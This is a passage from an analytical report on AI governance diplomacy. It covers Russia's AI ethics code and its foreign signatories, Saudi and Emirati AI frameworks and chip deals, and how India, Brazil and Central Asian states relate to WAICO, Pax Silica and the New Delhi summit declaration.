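The jump in September 2024 came from the International Technology Congress, where 423 organisations signed together. This doubled the total to 820, according to DataGuidance, a legal information service that took the figure from Russia's National Center for AI. Very few of the 423 can have been foreign, because the Alliance counted only 27 foreign signatories a month later.

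The Alliance also gave 27 as the foreign total in its November 2023 release, although more foreigners had joined in between. The figure fits the later date better, since the 15 from the Russia–Africa forum, the four from AI Journey and the eight from the ethics forum add up to exactly 27. This suggests that someone pasted the newer figure into the older release and that the count left out the Belarusians.

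The two figures for June 2025 are easier to reconcile. The Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* (2025), published before the ceremony, reported more than 50 foreign signatories. Another 33 signed that day, bringing the total to more than 80.

The code gained nearly 400 signatories between June 2025 and April 2026, most of them probably Russian. Headlines on the code's website from those months mention one signing ceremony, at which 73 organisations joined on 17 September 2025, and no round of foreign signings. The foreign share has therefore probably fallen. It was about 9 per cent in June 2025, and if the number of foreign signatories stayed at about 80, it would be 6 per cent of the 1,294 signatories in April 2026.

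The conferences continued in 2026. The second Global Digital Forum, held in Moscow in October, included talks on AI regulation and produced 150 agreements of various kinds, according to Kommersant's *На Глобальном цифровом форуме подписали 150 соглашений* (2026). Nechaev's *AI Journey — 2026 в Москве. Международная конференция по ИИ открылась* (2026) reports that AI Journey opened on 26 November with more than 30 speakers, including some from China, India and Brazil.

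### Who the foreign signatories are

The AI Alliance's list of foreign signatories, published in June 2025, has 84 numbered entries, but four organisations appear twice, leaving 80. The breakdown below classifies them based on their names, and a few could fit more than one category.

| Type | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 39 | Soft Azure, Laska Technologies, Engage AI |
| Associations, charities and non-profit centres | 24 | Serbian Artificial Intelligence Association, Digital India Foundation |
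| Universities | 9 | Kampala International University, University of Gondar |
| State institutes, centres and technology parks | 7 | Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute, Havana Science and Technology Park |
| Ministries | 1 | Ministry of Communication and Technology |

The companies are mostly small consultancies, software firms and event organisers, and none is known for building large AI models. Some signatories already had links to Russia, such as a Ghana–Russia trade centre, the Moroccan committee for the World Youth Festival, which is a Russian event, and Sberbank's subsidiary in Belarus. The ministry is probably Syria's, since Syria is among the countries listed and none of the others is an obvious match.

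The names and countries are in separate columns, so signatories can't be counted exactly by country, except in Belarus, whose eleven organisations are grouped together. The signatories come from 38 countries. Sixteen of the countries are African, from Morocco to Mozambique, nine are in the Middle East or the rest of Asia, five are former Soviet republics, and four are in Latin America. The other four are Serbia, Cyprus, Portugal and Britain. One entry reads "Burgundy", which is almost certainly a mistake for Burundi.

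The list includes no organisations from China, Egypt, Iran or the United Arab Emirates, so four of Russia's nine fellow BRICS members have no signatory. Organisations from India, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Ethiopia have signed, but their signatures do not amount to government endorsement.

The code has achieved very little if its aim is to win votes at the UN, since a consultancy in Riyadh cannot commit the Saudi foreign ministry to anything. But Russia has gained contacts, and the Alliance has started to organise them through an International Expert Council on AI Ethics, which has 40 members from 23 countries. A Saudi consultant, Fadwa AlBawardi, leads the council jointly with a Russian academic. Its main task is to produce a document on how different cultures interpret the same ethical principles.

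### The AI Alliance Network

On 11 December 2024 Putin launched a second project, the AI Alliance Network, at AI Journey. Any organisation that applies can sign the code, but the Network is for national AI associations and research institutes, and its founders must approve each member. Candidates first send a non-binding letter of intent, then sign a declaration of accession once approved. The letter's template describes the Network as independent but names the Russian AI Alliance as its manager for 2024 and 2025 (AI Alliance Network, 2025). Neznamov, who chairs the code's Commission, is also the Network's secretary general.

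Sberbank listed associations from Brazil, China, India, South Africa, Serbia and Indonesia among the first members of a professional club, according to a Reuters report in Dawn (2024). The members were to do joint research on technology and regulation and help sell AI products in one another's markets. Russia attracted a Chinese association to the club, but no Chinese body appeared on the code's list of signatories six months later.

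The AI Alliance Network held its second meeting in Moscow on 21 November 2025, during the AI Journey conference. It admitted 11 new members from Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and Asia, bringing its membership to 28 organisations from 21 countries. It also released *AI Horizons*, a report by scientists from several countries on the future of AI, according to Gulf News' *AI Alliance Network expands globally with launch of landmark report* (2025).

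Some of the foreign coverage came from the organisers or was paid for. The Jakarta Post's *The second AI Alliance Network meeting highlights major wins, signals broader expansion* (2025) is credited "Courtesy of AI Journey", and The Peninsula, a Qatari paper, labelled its article on Putin's conference speech as sponsored. The membership figures are plausible, but these articles are not evidence of outside interest in the Network's work.

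Two other Russian projects have similar names. RDIF launched a BRICS+ AI alliance, which is separate from the Network. The two are easy to confuse because RDIF also belongs to the AI Alliance and was one of the code's first signatories. In May 2026, Putin announced another initiative, to bring together businesses and scientists from several countries (*Putin announces international AI alliance*, 2026). It is unclear whether this is a new body or an expansion of the Network.

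### What Russia has to offer

Russian officials present the code as practical, voluntary and open to everyone. Signing is free, signatories follow their own country's law, and the Commission will share its guidance on medicine or education with anyone who wants it. In June 2025 Neznamov described the code as a "unifying platform" and cited the 33 new signatories as proof of worldwide demand. Putin has also spoken of demand in Asia, Africa and Latin America for Russia's experience with AI, according to TV BRICS (2024). These claims have some basis, since a small firm in Niger or Tanzania is unlikely to have been consulted on the EU's AI Act, whereas Russian organisers will invite it to a conference and put it on a register. The Alliance has also said openly that the code strengthens the position of Russia and its partners in the world technology market.

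Russia's recruitment is weakened by how little it can offer countries after they sign. Governments that signed up to WAICO hope for training, models and computing power, and Russia is badly placed to supply computing power. Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Western sanctions have led the world's main chipmakers to stop exporting to Russia. Gref admitted in 2023 that graphics processors, the chips on which AI systems are trained, were the hardest hardware for Russia to replace. At AI Journey in 2025, Putin promised that nuclear power would allow steady growth in computing capacity, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions* (2025). But electricity was never Russia's main shortage, and Russia will have few chips to share because it cannot buy enough for itself.

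Sanctions may also deter larger foreign companies and universities, for which a public link to Sberbank carries legal and reputational risks. That would help explain why so many signatories are small, though small firms are also the most likely to want the publicity.

Besides promoting its own code, Russia has signed the WAICO agreement, which the government approved in November 2026, according to Sostav's *Правительство РФ одобрило создание международной организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026).

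## What do Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates promote, and to whom?

Unlike Russia, which has an ethics code to offer but few chips, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have money, cheap energy and, when the US government allows it, advanced chips bought from American companies. Saudi Arabia writes AI principles and promotes them to Muslim and developing countries through international bodies, some of them based in Riyadh. The UAE has a national AI charter, but there is no procedure for foreign governments to sign it, and Emirati officials look for partners mainly through investment, data centres and summits.

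Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates belong to the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), a bloc of six monarchies that also includes Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar. All six have published national AI strategies, according to the Middle East Institute (2026), a Washington think tank. In its primer, the institute describes AI as the Gulf's bet on wealth and influence after oil.

### Saudi Arabia's principles at home

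The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government agency, published its AI Ethics Principles in August 2022 and a second version in September 2023. Each of the seven principles has controls that organisations should apply, according to GCC BDI's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0*. The principles cover everyone who designs, deploys or uses an AI system, and people affected by one, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's article of the same title.

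SDAIA has more power over its AI principles than most bodies that write such texts. Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations* explains that a cabinet resolution made SDAIA the main Saudi authority for data and AI, and that SDAIA has since issued a risk management framework to carry out that role. SDAIA supervises and enforces the principles, and organisations that adopt them must nominate people to AI ethics roles, according to Morrison Foerster's *Saudi Arabia*. That wording suggests that adoption is optional. A foreign government that borrows the principles does not also get an agency like SDAIA to enforce them.

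### The Digital Cooperation Organization

Saudi Arabia got its first foreign signatures through the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), an intergovernmental body founded in 2020 and based in Riyadh. All eleven members at the time adopted the Riyadh AI Call for Action on 13 September 2022, the first day of a Saudi AI summit. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Digital Cooperation Organization Adopts Riyadh AI Declaration* lists them as Bahrain, Cyprus, Djibouti, Jordan, Kuwait, Morocco, Nigeria, Oman, Pakistan, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia.

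The Call for Action is mostly about development. Its seven pillars include closing the digital divide, helping poor communities, promoting fairness, and using AI against climate change. The Digital Cooperation Organization (2022) announced that members would push for AI literacy, better infrastructure and "comprehensive AI ethical guidelines", but gave no deadlines or funding amounts. The Saudi agency SDAIA issued the press release, publicizing a text that eleven governments had adopted.

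The ethical guidelines took almost two and a half years. In February 2025 ministers from the member states, by then 16, met in Jordan and adopted the DCO Principles for Ethical AI. The meeting's declaration, the Digital Cooperation Organization's *DCO Path for Digital Resilience and Social Prosperity* (2025), also endorsed an AI Ethics Evaluator, a tool that helps organisations find possible human rights problems in their own systems and recommends changes. Kuwait, Ghana and Jordan had piloted a second tool, for writing national AI plans. The organisation delivered the guidelines it had promised, but members adopted the principles only "as a reference", and the declaration does not require any company to use the evaluator.

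At the same meeting, ministers endorsed model contract clauses for companies that send data between member states. This decision was less prominent but may matter more, because courts can enforce the clauses once companies copy them into contracts, which they cannot do with a principle of fairness.

The five newer members were Bangladesh, Gambia, Ghana, Greece and Qatar. Greece and Cyprus are also in the European Union, so their companies must already follow the EU's AI Act, and the DCO principles add little for them. The UAE has not joined. Neither Riyadh nor Abu Dhabi has given a reason, but their competition to be the region's technology centre is a plausible one. UN Secretary-General Guterres addressed the next assembly in February 2026, and JURIST's *UN secretary general discusses future of AI accountability* still reported 16 members. That assembly met in Kuwait under the theme "Digital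 Prosperity in the Age of AI", according to Ghanem (2026), in *No longer a future concept*.

### The Riyadh Charter and its religious appeal

The Riyadh Charter on AI for the Islamic World has the most signatories of any Saudi framework. SDAIA made it with ICESCO, the Islamic world's Rabat-based counterpart to UNESCO. ICESCO started the project, and its Executive Council approved an outline in December 2022, when the charter was also supposed to cover the metaverse. ICESCO then held workshops, including one in Muscat with participants from 23 member states, and SDAIA joined to finish the text. The two launched the charter at the Riyadh AI summit in September 2024.

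ICESCO made its case for another charter in ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024), a paper for education ministers. It found three faults in existing AI ethics texts:

- they claim to be universal but ignore local cultures
- they try to cover every sector and so stay abstract
- they treat public and commercial uses of AI alike

ICESCO proposed a "local universal", meaning principles that start from Islamic values but that non-Muslims could also accept. The paper presents AI as a continuation of Islam's scientific tradition and calls for AI to be used in ways that respect the central role of the family. It also draws on Western work, and its listed inspirations include the OECD principles, the European Commission's guidelines and the Asilomar principles, which came out of a 2017 conference in California.

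The charter's design, as described in 2024, included a new principle of "truth and authenticity", under which AI should add to human knowledge and protect the integrity of intellectual work. It listed virtues for developers, such as wisdom and competence, and separate rules for AI systems, people and institutions. The charter would also set up an annual conference of ministers and ways for people harmed by AI to obtain redress and compensation.

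Little of this remains in the agreement that ICESCO and SDAIA signed in December 2025 to put the charter into practice. ICESCO (2025) lists seven principles as the agreement's basis, and they are SDAIA's own seven with one word added. The DCO's list is also similar.

| SDAIA's national principles (2023) | Riyadh Charter, as listed in 2025 | DCO principles (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Integrity and fairness | Fairness and non-discrimination |
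| Privacy and security | Privacy and security | Privacy |
| Humanity | Humanity | Human autonomy and oversight |
| Social and environmental benefits | Social and environmental benefits | Human-centred development and social benefit; sustainability and environmental impact |
| Reliability and safety | Reliability and safety | No equivalent |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability |
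| Accountability and responsibility | Accountability and responsibility | Accountability |

Most likely, SDAIA brought its national list to the final drafting and ICESCO accepted it. The seven could also be a summary chosen for the 2025 agreement, with the more unusual ideas still in the charter behind it. Either way, the two organisations are working from a list that has the faults ICESCO complained about, as it is general, applies to every sector and contains nothing specifically Islamic. The most serious loss is compensation, the one part that might have given an injured person something to claim.

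All 53 ICESCO member states, including Iran and the UAE, which disagree on many other issues, approved the charter at an Executive Council meeting in Tunisia in early 2025, according to Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025). Religious scholars also supported the charter. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of Islamic jurists, discussed AI at a session in Doha in May 2025, and participants praised the charter as a moral and strategic compass, according to ICESCO and SDAIA's *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026). That endorsement was not entirely independent of ICESCO. ICESCO's director-general, Salim AlMalik, was the session's rapporteur and chaired the committee that drafted the session's decisions, according to ICESCO's *Riyadh Charter on AI Ethics a Moral Compass* (2025).

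The follow-up has been slow. The agreement to implement the charter came 15 months after the charter's launch. It commits to joint initiatives, training and the safe use of AI, again without amounts. ICESCO also launched an Islamic World AI Index in Baku, and Leaders MENA's *Riyadh Charter Launches Islamic World AI Readiness Index* described the index as a major result of the charter. The index can show governments how ready they are for AI, but it is not evidence that any of them has changed a rule.

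### A UNESCO centre in Riyadh

Saudi Arabia reaches beyond the Muslim world through UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021, and Saudi officials have helped carry it out. The Saudi cabinet approved the International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE) in July 2023, and that November UNESCO made it a Category 2 centre. Such centres work under UNESCO's name but are legally separate from it and funded by the host country. Riyadh Daily's *ICAIRE Classified as UNESCO Category 2 Center* reported that Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and the centre signed the agreement at the September 2024 summit.

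ICAIRE does research, promotes AI ethics, widens access to AI education in developing countries and gives policy advice. Its programmes include AI training for women and help for North African countries that are building Arabic-language AI. Middle East AI News' *Saudi cabinet approves ICAIRE statute* called ICAIRE a soft power play. The cabinet approved the statute only in 2026, three years after ICAIRE was founded, giving it legal and financial independence. That independence is limited, since SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, chairs ICAIRE's board, and the OECD's database of AI policies lists SDAIA as the organisation responsible for it.

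In September 2026 Riyadh hosted UNESCO's fourth global forum on AI ethics, attended by more than 60 ministers and international representatives. After a closed ministerial meeting on 15 September, Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and ICAIRE issued a joint statement. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026) reported that Alghamdi co-chaired the meeting with UNESCO's deputy director-general. Alghamdi represented Saudi Arabia and also chairs ICAIRE, so two of the three parties that issued the statement are tied to the same Saudi official. The visiting ministers did not issue the statement, and attending the forum does not mean they signed it.

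The statement asks UNESCO to help governments write national strategies based on the 2021 Recommendation, with allowance for different cultures and capacities, and asks for particular attention to developing countries, especially in Africa, according to allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026). At the opening, Alghamdi similarly called for common principles with policies tailored to national priorities and cultural contexts, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). This is the usual Saudi position, and many governments can accept it because it lets each of them decide what the common principles require.

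Hosting also let Saudi officials promote their own systems. At the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh in December 2024, the Saudi communications ministry published the non-binding *Riyadh Declaration* (MCIT, 2024). It proposes shared international standards and audits for AI, which go further than the Riyadh Charter's seven principles. It also proposes a digital identity for every person and presents Absher, the Saudi government's services platform, as a model. Human rights groups have criticised Absher for helping male guardians control women's travel.

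### Abu Dhabi as investor and host

*The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which the UAE government published in 2024, sets out twelve principles. Several are standard, such as safety, privacy, transparency, human oversight and the reduction of bias. Others read more like investment promotion. Under the principle of "technological excellence", for example, the UAE seeks global leadership in AI. The charter's objectives include improving the country's global standing, and its expected results include attracting investment. It does not mention religion.

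The charter encourages people to modify or remove systems that pose risks and calls for compliance with treaties and local law, but it sets no tests, penalties or reporting duties. The UAE followed it in October 2024 with an official foreign-policy position on AI, built around advancement, cooperation, community, ethics, sustainability and safety. These six headings commit Emirati diplomats to very little and are compatible with almost any text another government might propose.

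Emirati diplomacy relies more on spending. In May 2024 Microsoft and G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, announced a data centre powered by geothermal energy in Kenya, part of a planned $1 billion investment. In November 2025, at the G20 summit in Johannesburg, the UAE announced another $1 billion for AI projects in African countries. The Abu Dhabi Exports Office, which helps Emirati companies sell abroad, was to manage that money, so much of it will probably pay for Emirati products and services. Both announcements were of future spending, and the Kenyan project began as a letter of intent.

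AI models are the part of its offer that the UAE has clearly delivered. Since 2023, an Abu Dhabi government research institute has released its Falcon models for anyone to download, and G42 helped build Jais, an open Arabic model. A ministry in Senegal or Jordan can use them without signing an agreement. But by late 2026, Chinese developers were offering stronger models on similar terms, so the free Emirati models are less valuable than they were.

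The UAE also promotes AI governance commercially. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, G42 signed a preliminary agreement with Credo AI, an American company that makes AI governance software, to offer governments and businesses risk-monitoring tools, policy design and training. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported the agreement, the UAE's endorsement of the summit's declaration and its plan to host the AI summit in 2028. Host governments usually write the first draft of a summit's declaration, so hosting could give the UAE more influence over a global text than its charter has.

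These approaches bring different kinds of support. Saudi Arabia's appeal to a shared religion and region won the approval of 53 governments for a charter they could approve without giving anything up. The UAE has no comparable list of supporters, but a country that accepts an Emirati data centre has to provide land, electricity and rules for the data, and will deal with Abu Dhabi for years afterwards. Neither government has asked its partners for substantial ethical commitments.

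Qatar has less of its own to promote. It published a national AI strategy, but it mostly takes part in other governments' frameworks. It joined the DCO and approved the Riyadh Charter with the rest of ICESCO.

### American chips and their conditions

The United States has influence over these efforts because it controls chip exports. Since October 2023, American companies have needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to the Gulf, under the same rules that tightened sales to China. The US government worried that Chinese companies would get the chips, or access to them, through the Gulf. G42 responded by removing Chinese equipment from its systems, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company, with security commitments that the American and Emirati governments supported.

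President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025 and announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. In return, the UAE agreed to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, to prevent the diversion of American technology, and to invest in data centres in the United States at least as large as those it was getting. Approval for the chips took until November 2025, when the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips each, on condition that both met strict security and reporting requirements. Those numbers are small compared with the plans for the campus.

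*US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that on 10 July 2026 the United States loosened its controls on exports of Nvidia chips, military equipment, satellites and spacecraft to the UAE, and pointed to the country's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. A headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) made the connection more directly, stating that the chip curbs were relaxed after Emirati support in the Iran conflict. Access to chips therefore depended on military alignment as well as on safeguards. In November, Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reported that Israel, the UAE and Qatar were deepening regional cooperation with Washington, which wanted to reduce China's advantage in technology.

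These conditions cover who may have access to the chips and where the chips may go, rather than ethics in the sense of the Saudi or Emirati charters. But they are binding, and Washington can withhold the next licence if they are broken. On security at least, the UAE has accepted far more specific duties from the United States than it has accepted, or asked others to accept, in any AI ethics framework.

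China still has a large presence in the Gulf. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have built data centres and supplied telecoms networks there for nearly a decade. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) called the shift towards American partners fragile because that equipment is still in use. It also argued that cheap, open Chinese models give Gulf states an alternative that American chip policy cannot easily block.

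### Why only Oman joined WAICO

Oman is the only one of the six GCC states among the 37 named signatories of WAICO, China's new organisation in Shanghai. In the Omani Foreign Ministry's *Oman joins Global AI Cooperation Organisation* (2026), Ali bin Amer Al Shidhani, the undersecretary who signed, said he expected membership to bring better AI capabilities, other members' expertise in governance, and access to the latest research and technology. He also wanted Oman to play an active part in shaping international rules. Oman has had no chip deals on the Emirati or Saudi scale, so it had less to lose by signing.

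Neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE seems to have explained its absence. The likely reason is access to American chips. The United States eased its controls on chip exports to the UAE six days before the signing in Shanghai, and joining a Chinese organisation whose functions include coordinating members' technical standards would have been awkward then. There is no evidence that American officials asked either government to stay away.

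Dependence on American technology does not by itself keep a country out, though. Malaysia hosts large American-owned data centres and needs American chips, but it signed anyway. The Gulf arrangements may differ because governments negotiated them and the 2025 approvals went to named companies, which makes any political offence easier to punish.

Saudi Arabia and the UAE also had little to gain from joining the Shanghai organisation. China promised an AI application centre to the whole Arab League, to which both belong, and its open models are free to everyone. Both countries can pay for their own training and computing power. Each is trying to be a host itself, so being one of 38 members in Shanghai and paying annual dues has limited appeal. This explanation is also an inference, but it doesn't depend on Washington's view.

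In *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, Gloria Shkurti Özdemir (2026) compares the Chinese organisation with Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on AI supply chains launched in December 2025. She argues that states are managing their dependencies at each layer of the technology, from minerals to legal norms, rather than picking sides. The Gulf fits this description quite well. The UAE buys American chips, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi alongside China, and belongs to BRICS. It could also still become an observer at WAICO, which can admit non-members in that role once its agreement takes effect.

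## What do India, Brazil and the Central Asian states want from AI governance?

Access to American chips probably helped keep Saudi Arabia and the UAE out of WAICO, and is part of the reason India stayed out too. Brazil and four Central Asian states signed. These governments all depend heavily on AI from other countries. They want affordable models and computing power, training for their own people, and a say in rules that others would otherwise write. They differ over whose institutions they will join to get those things.

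### What governments endorsed in New Delhi

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park. Indian officials organized it around seven pillars, called chakras. The summit's declaration includes at least one voluntary output for each pillar (AI Impact Summit, 2026).

| Pillar | Voluntary product |
|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
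| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of AI uses that other countries can copy |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a shared store of tools, benchmarks and good practice |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging experience |
| Human capital | Guiding principles on reskilling and a workforce playbook |
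| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles on efficient AI and an infrastructure playbook |

Governments mostly "take note" of these products, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without committing to anything. The declaration has no deadlines, budget or follow-up body.

The declaration kept gaining endorsers after the summit. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) counted 88 by 21 February and 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. The 91 are 89 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Russia and Ukraine are both on the list, as are Iran and Israel, but Pakistan and South Africa are not.

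The United States and Britain had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier, so their endorsement was a success for Indian diplomacy. India won it with a text that contained very little to object to. American officials could accept its reference to "industry-led voluntary measures", and Chinese officials could accept its reference to respect for national sovereignty. The declaration does not mention safety, human rights or human oversight.

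Indian ministers go further in their speeches than the summit declaration does. Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, told a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026 that AI governance must rest on human oversight, human rights and the prevention of misuse, according to ANI's *India Urges Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Global Dialogue in Geneva* (2026). He added that the summit had reflected these principles. Speakers there may well have raised them, but the declaration includes none of the three.

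Singh's other points in Geneva better show what India wants. He said that the Global South could not participate meaningfully in AI governance until it had closed its "glaring capacity gaps", and he called the UN the right place to reach agreement. He described India's domestic approach as growth for everyone "without stifling innovation". India has no general AI law, and its national guidelines rely mostly on existing statutes and voluntary measures. The demands on other governments in the New Delhi text are therefore about as strict as those India places on its own companies.

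### Why India stays out of Chinese-led texts

India is the only one of the five countries that gave BRICS its name to have stayed out of WAICO, according to Vajiram & Ravi's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, a guide for Indian civil service candidates. Earlier, at their September 2025 summit in Tianjin, SCO leaders issued a separate statement on AI. The translation in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* lists nine of the ten member states at the top, omitting India.

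Much of that statement would have been awkward for India. The nine leaders welcomed China's capacity-building plan, the UN "group of friends" that China set up with Zambia, and Russia's AI Journey conference. They also promised to coordinate "development strategies, governance rules, and technical standards", and China later wrote almost exactly the same task into the WAICO agreement.

India did adopt the summit's general declaration, as The Tribune's *At Tianjing Summit, India other SCO member countries commit to collaborate* (2025) reported. In the declaration's paragraphs on AI, the leaders affirmed every country's equal right to develop and use AI and agreed to guard against its risks together. So India accepts general SCO language on AI but seems to object to endorsing Chinese and Russian projects. The Wire, an Indian news site, notes that India has also declined to endorse the Belt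 and Road programme and the SCO's development strategy to 2030, and that drafters work around this by leaving such projects to "interested Member States".

Before the Tianjin summit, one unnamed Indian official promised a "calibrated" response to the Chinese proposal, and another said India could press for international norms without joining the new body, according to Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China's Global AI Body*. The magazine expected India to endorse wording in the summit declaration that welcomed the body, but the declaration's AI paragraphs did not mention it.

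Since July 2026 the explanations have come mostly from analysts. The Week's opinion article *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) suggested security concerns and India's alignment with other powers. Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* pointed to tensions between the two countries. Indian and Chinese soldiers fought a deadly battle on the border in 2020, and India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps soon afterwards. Pakistan, India's main rival, is also a founding signatory. Kapoor and Saad, two Indian analysts, stress a different worry, that a country without its own AI could become dependent on a foreign supplier.

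India has accepted a good deal of dependence on the United States, so concern about dependence does not fully explain the choice. On the last day of its own summit, India signed the declaration of the US-led Pax Silica. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, sees access to AI technology as the attraction. In January 2025 the Biden administration had put India in a second tier of countries that needed licences for advanced chips. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May, and the Pax Silica declaration offers trusted partners the full range of AI technology, so far without a licensing condition. India needs this access because its subsidised computing power for researchers and start-ups runs on Nvidia and Google chips.

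Bhandari doubts that India will simply follow Washington. He expects it to hedge against depending on the United States as well, and he thinks any ban on Chinese suppliers would be India's own decision, as was its decision on Huawei's role in its telecoms networks. Indian companies may also keep buying cheap Chinese hardware whatever their government prefers.

The Week's article warned that staying out of WAICO could isolate India while other BRICS members shape the rules in Shanghai. That is possible, but WAICO has not yet adopted any rules, and India can still argue its case in BRICS, the SCO and the UN, so it loses little by waiting for now.

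### Brazil's harder demands

Brazil has asked for more specific protections than India has. It held the BRICS presidency in 2025, and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva linked AI to inequality at the Rio de Janeiro summit that July. He told the other leaders that AI must not become a privilege for a few countries or "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires", according to D'Auria's article for Brazil's BRICS presidency, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*.

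Brazil's aims were partly about American technology companies. Its Supreme Court blocked the social network X for more than a month in 2024 after X's owner, Elon Musk, defied court orders. Ten days before the BRICS summit in Rio, the court made platforms liable for more of what their users post. Brazilian negotiators also wanted BRICS to address jobs, AI's environmental impact, market concentration and payment for creators whose work trains AI systems. The leaders' statement on AI touches on all of these and affirms each country's right to write its own rules.

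Brazil's domestic AI bill is closer to the EU's AI Act than to anything China or Russia promotes. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. It would sort AI systems by risk, ban a few uses, give people a right to human review of certain automated decisions, and set fines of up to 50 million reais (about $9 million) or 2 per cent of a company's revenue in Brazil.

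Brazil's AI bill matches Lula's programme abroad more closely on some issues than on others. It comes closest on copyright, requiring AI developers to disclose the protected works they used and, in commercial cases, to pay for them. On jobs, the authorities would write guidelines to limit the harm to workers, and on the environment the senators settled for research and certification programmes. The biggest gap is on platforms, where senators took the algorithms that recommend social media posts off the list of high-risk systems after heavy opposition from technology companies and right-wing parties. Lula could therefore get other governments to agree in principle to measures on platforms that his own legislature would not enact.

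Brazil signed the WAICO agreement on the first day, although the agreement contains none of these protections. Its reasons must be inferred from its circumstances. China has been Brazil's largest trading partner since 2009, and Brazil's AI plan for 2024 to 2028, worth about 23 billion reais, depends on hardware that the country does not make. The agreement also leaves Brazilian law unchanged, so Brazil can take part and still regulate AI as the EU does.

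Relations with Washington probably also mattered. In July 2025 President Trump threatened a 50 per cent tariff on Brazilian goods, partly over court orders against American social media companies, and his officials opened a trade investigation that covered Brazil's digital rules. By the time of the Shanghai ceremony, Brazil had good reason to want other technology partners. But it did not break with the richer democracies, and had endorsed the New Delhi declaration alongside them that February.

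### Three Central Asian bids to be the hub

Central Asian governments are less able to set rules for others, so they have concentrated on attracting institutions. Tajikistan, a country of about 10 million people, sponsored a resolution on how AI could help the region develop sustainably, and the UN General Assembly adopted it on 25 July 2025. The resolution is not binding, but it gave the region a UN text about its own needs.

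Tajikistan also wants to build a regional AI centre in its capital, Dushanbe. At Tianjin, SCO leaders welcomed the resolution but only noted the plan for the centre, according to Geopolitechs. That left Tajikistan to look for funding. Its best asset is cheap hydropower, which supplies nearly all of its electricity. But the country has long rationed power in winter, and a data centre needs a steady supply.

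In 2025 Kazakhstan opened Alem.AI, an international centre for AI training, research and start-up support, in its capital, Astana. Leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) took note of a proposal to use the centre to encourage innovation across the organisation. In November 2025 Kazakhstan became the first country in the region to pass a general AI law. At the SCO's Bishkek summit in September 2026, it proposed a regional network of AI centres linking universities, research institutes and companies, according to *SCO expands cooperation on AI, computing and information security* (2026) by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy.

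Uzbekistan made the most ambitious proposal in Bishkek. President Shavkat Mirziyoyev called for a partnership between the SCO and WAICO, an open multilingual collection of AI training data, and an SCO forum on AI that Uzbekistan would host (President of Uzbekistan, 2026). Kun.uz, an Uzbek news site, reported that he wanted the SCO to be among WAICO's first partners.

The data collection would meet a practical need. Developers train most large models mainly on English and a few other widely used languages, and the models tend to perform worse in Uzbek, Tajik or Kyrgyz. A shared collection could help the region's developers, and it would also make it easier for Chinese and Russian developers to support these languages.

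The partnership could be harder to agree on, because India could block a formal link between the SCO and a body it has chosen not to join. More likely, the SCO will reach its usual compromise, in which the interested members go ahead and India stays out.

Dushanbe, Astana and Tashkent are competing for much the same role as regional hubs, and there may not be enough demand for three. The competition suits China, which can offer projects to each. At the same summit, China promised SCO members 100 technology projects over three years.

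### Kazakhstan in both camps

On 25 June 2026, Kazakhstan became the first country in its region to join Pax Silica, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026). Three weeks later it signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. In August it was the only country known to belong to both, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). The article connects this to Kazakhstan's "multi-vector" foreign policy of keeping useful relations with rival powers.

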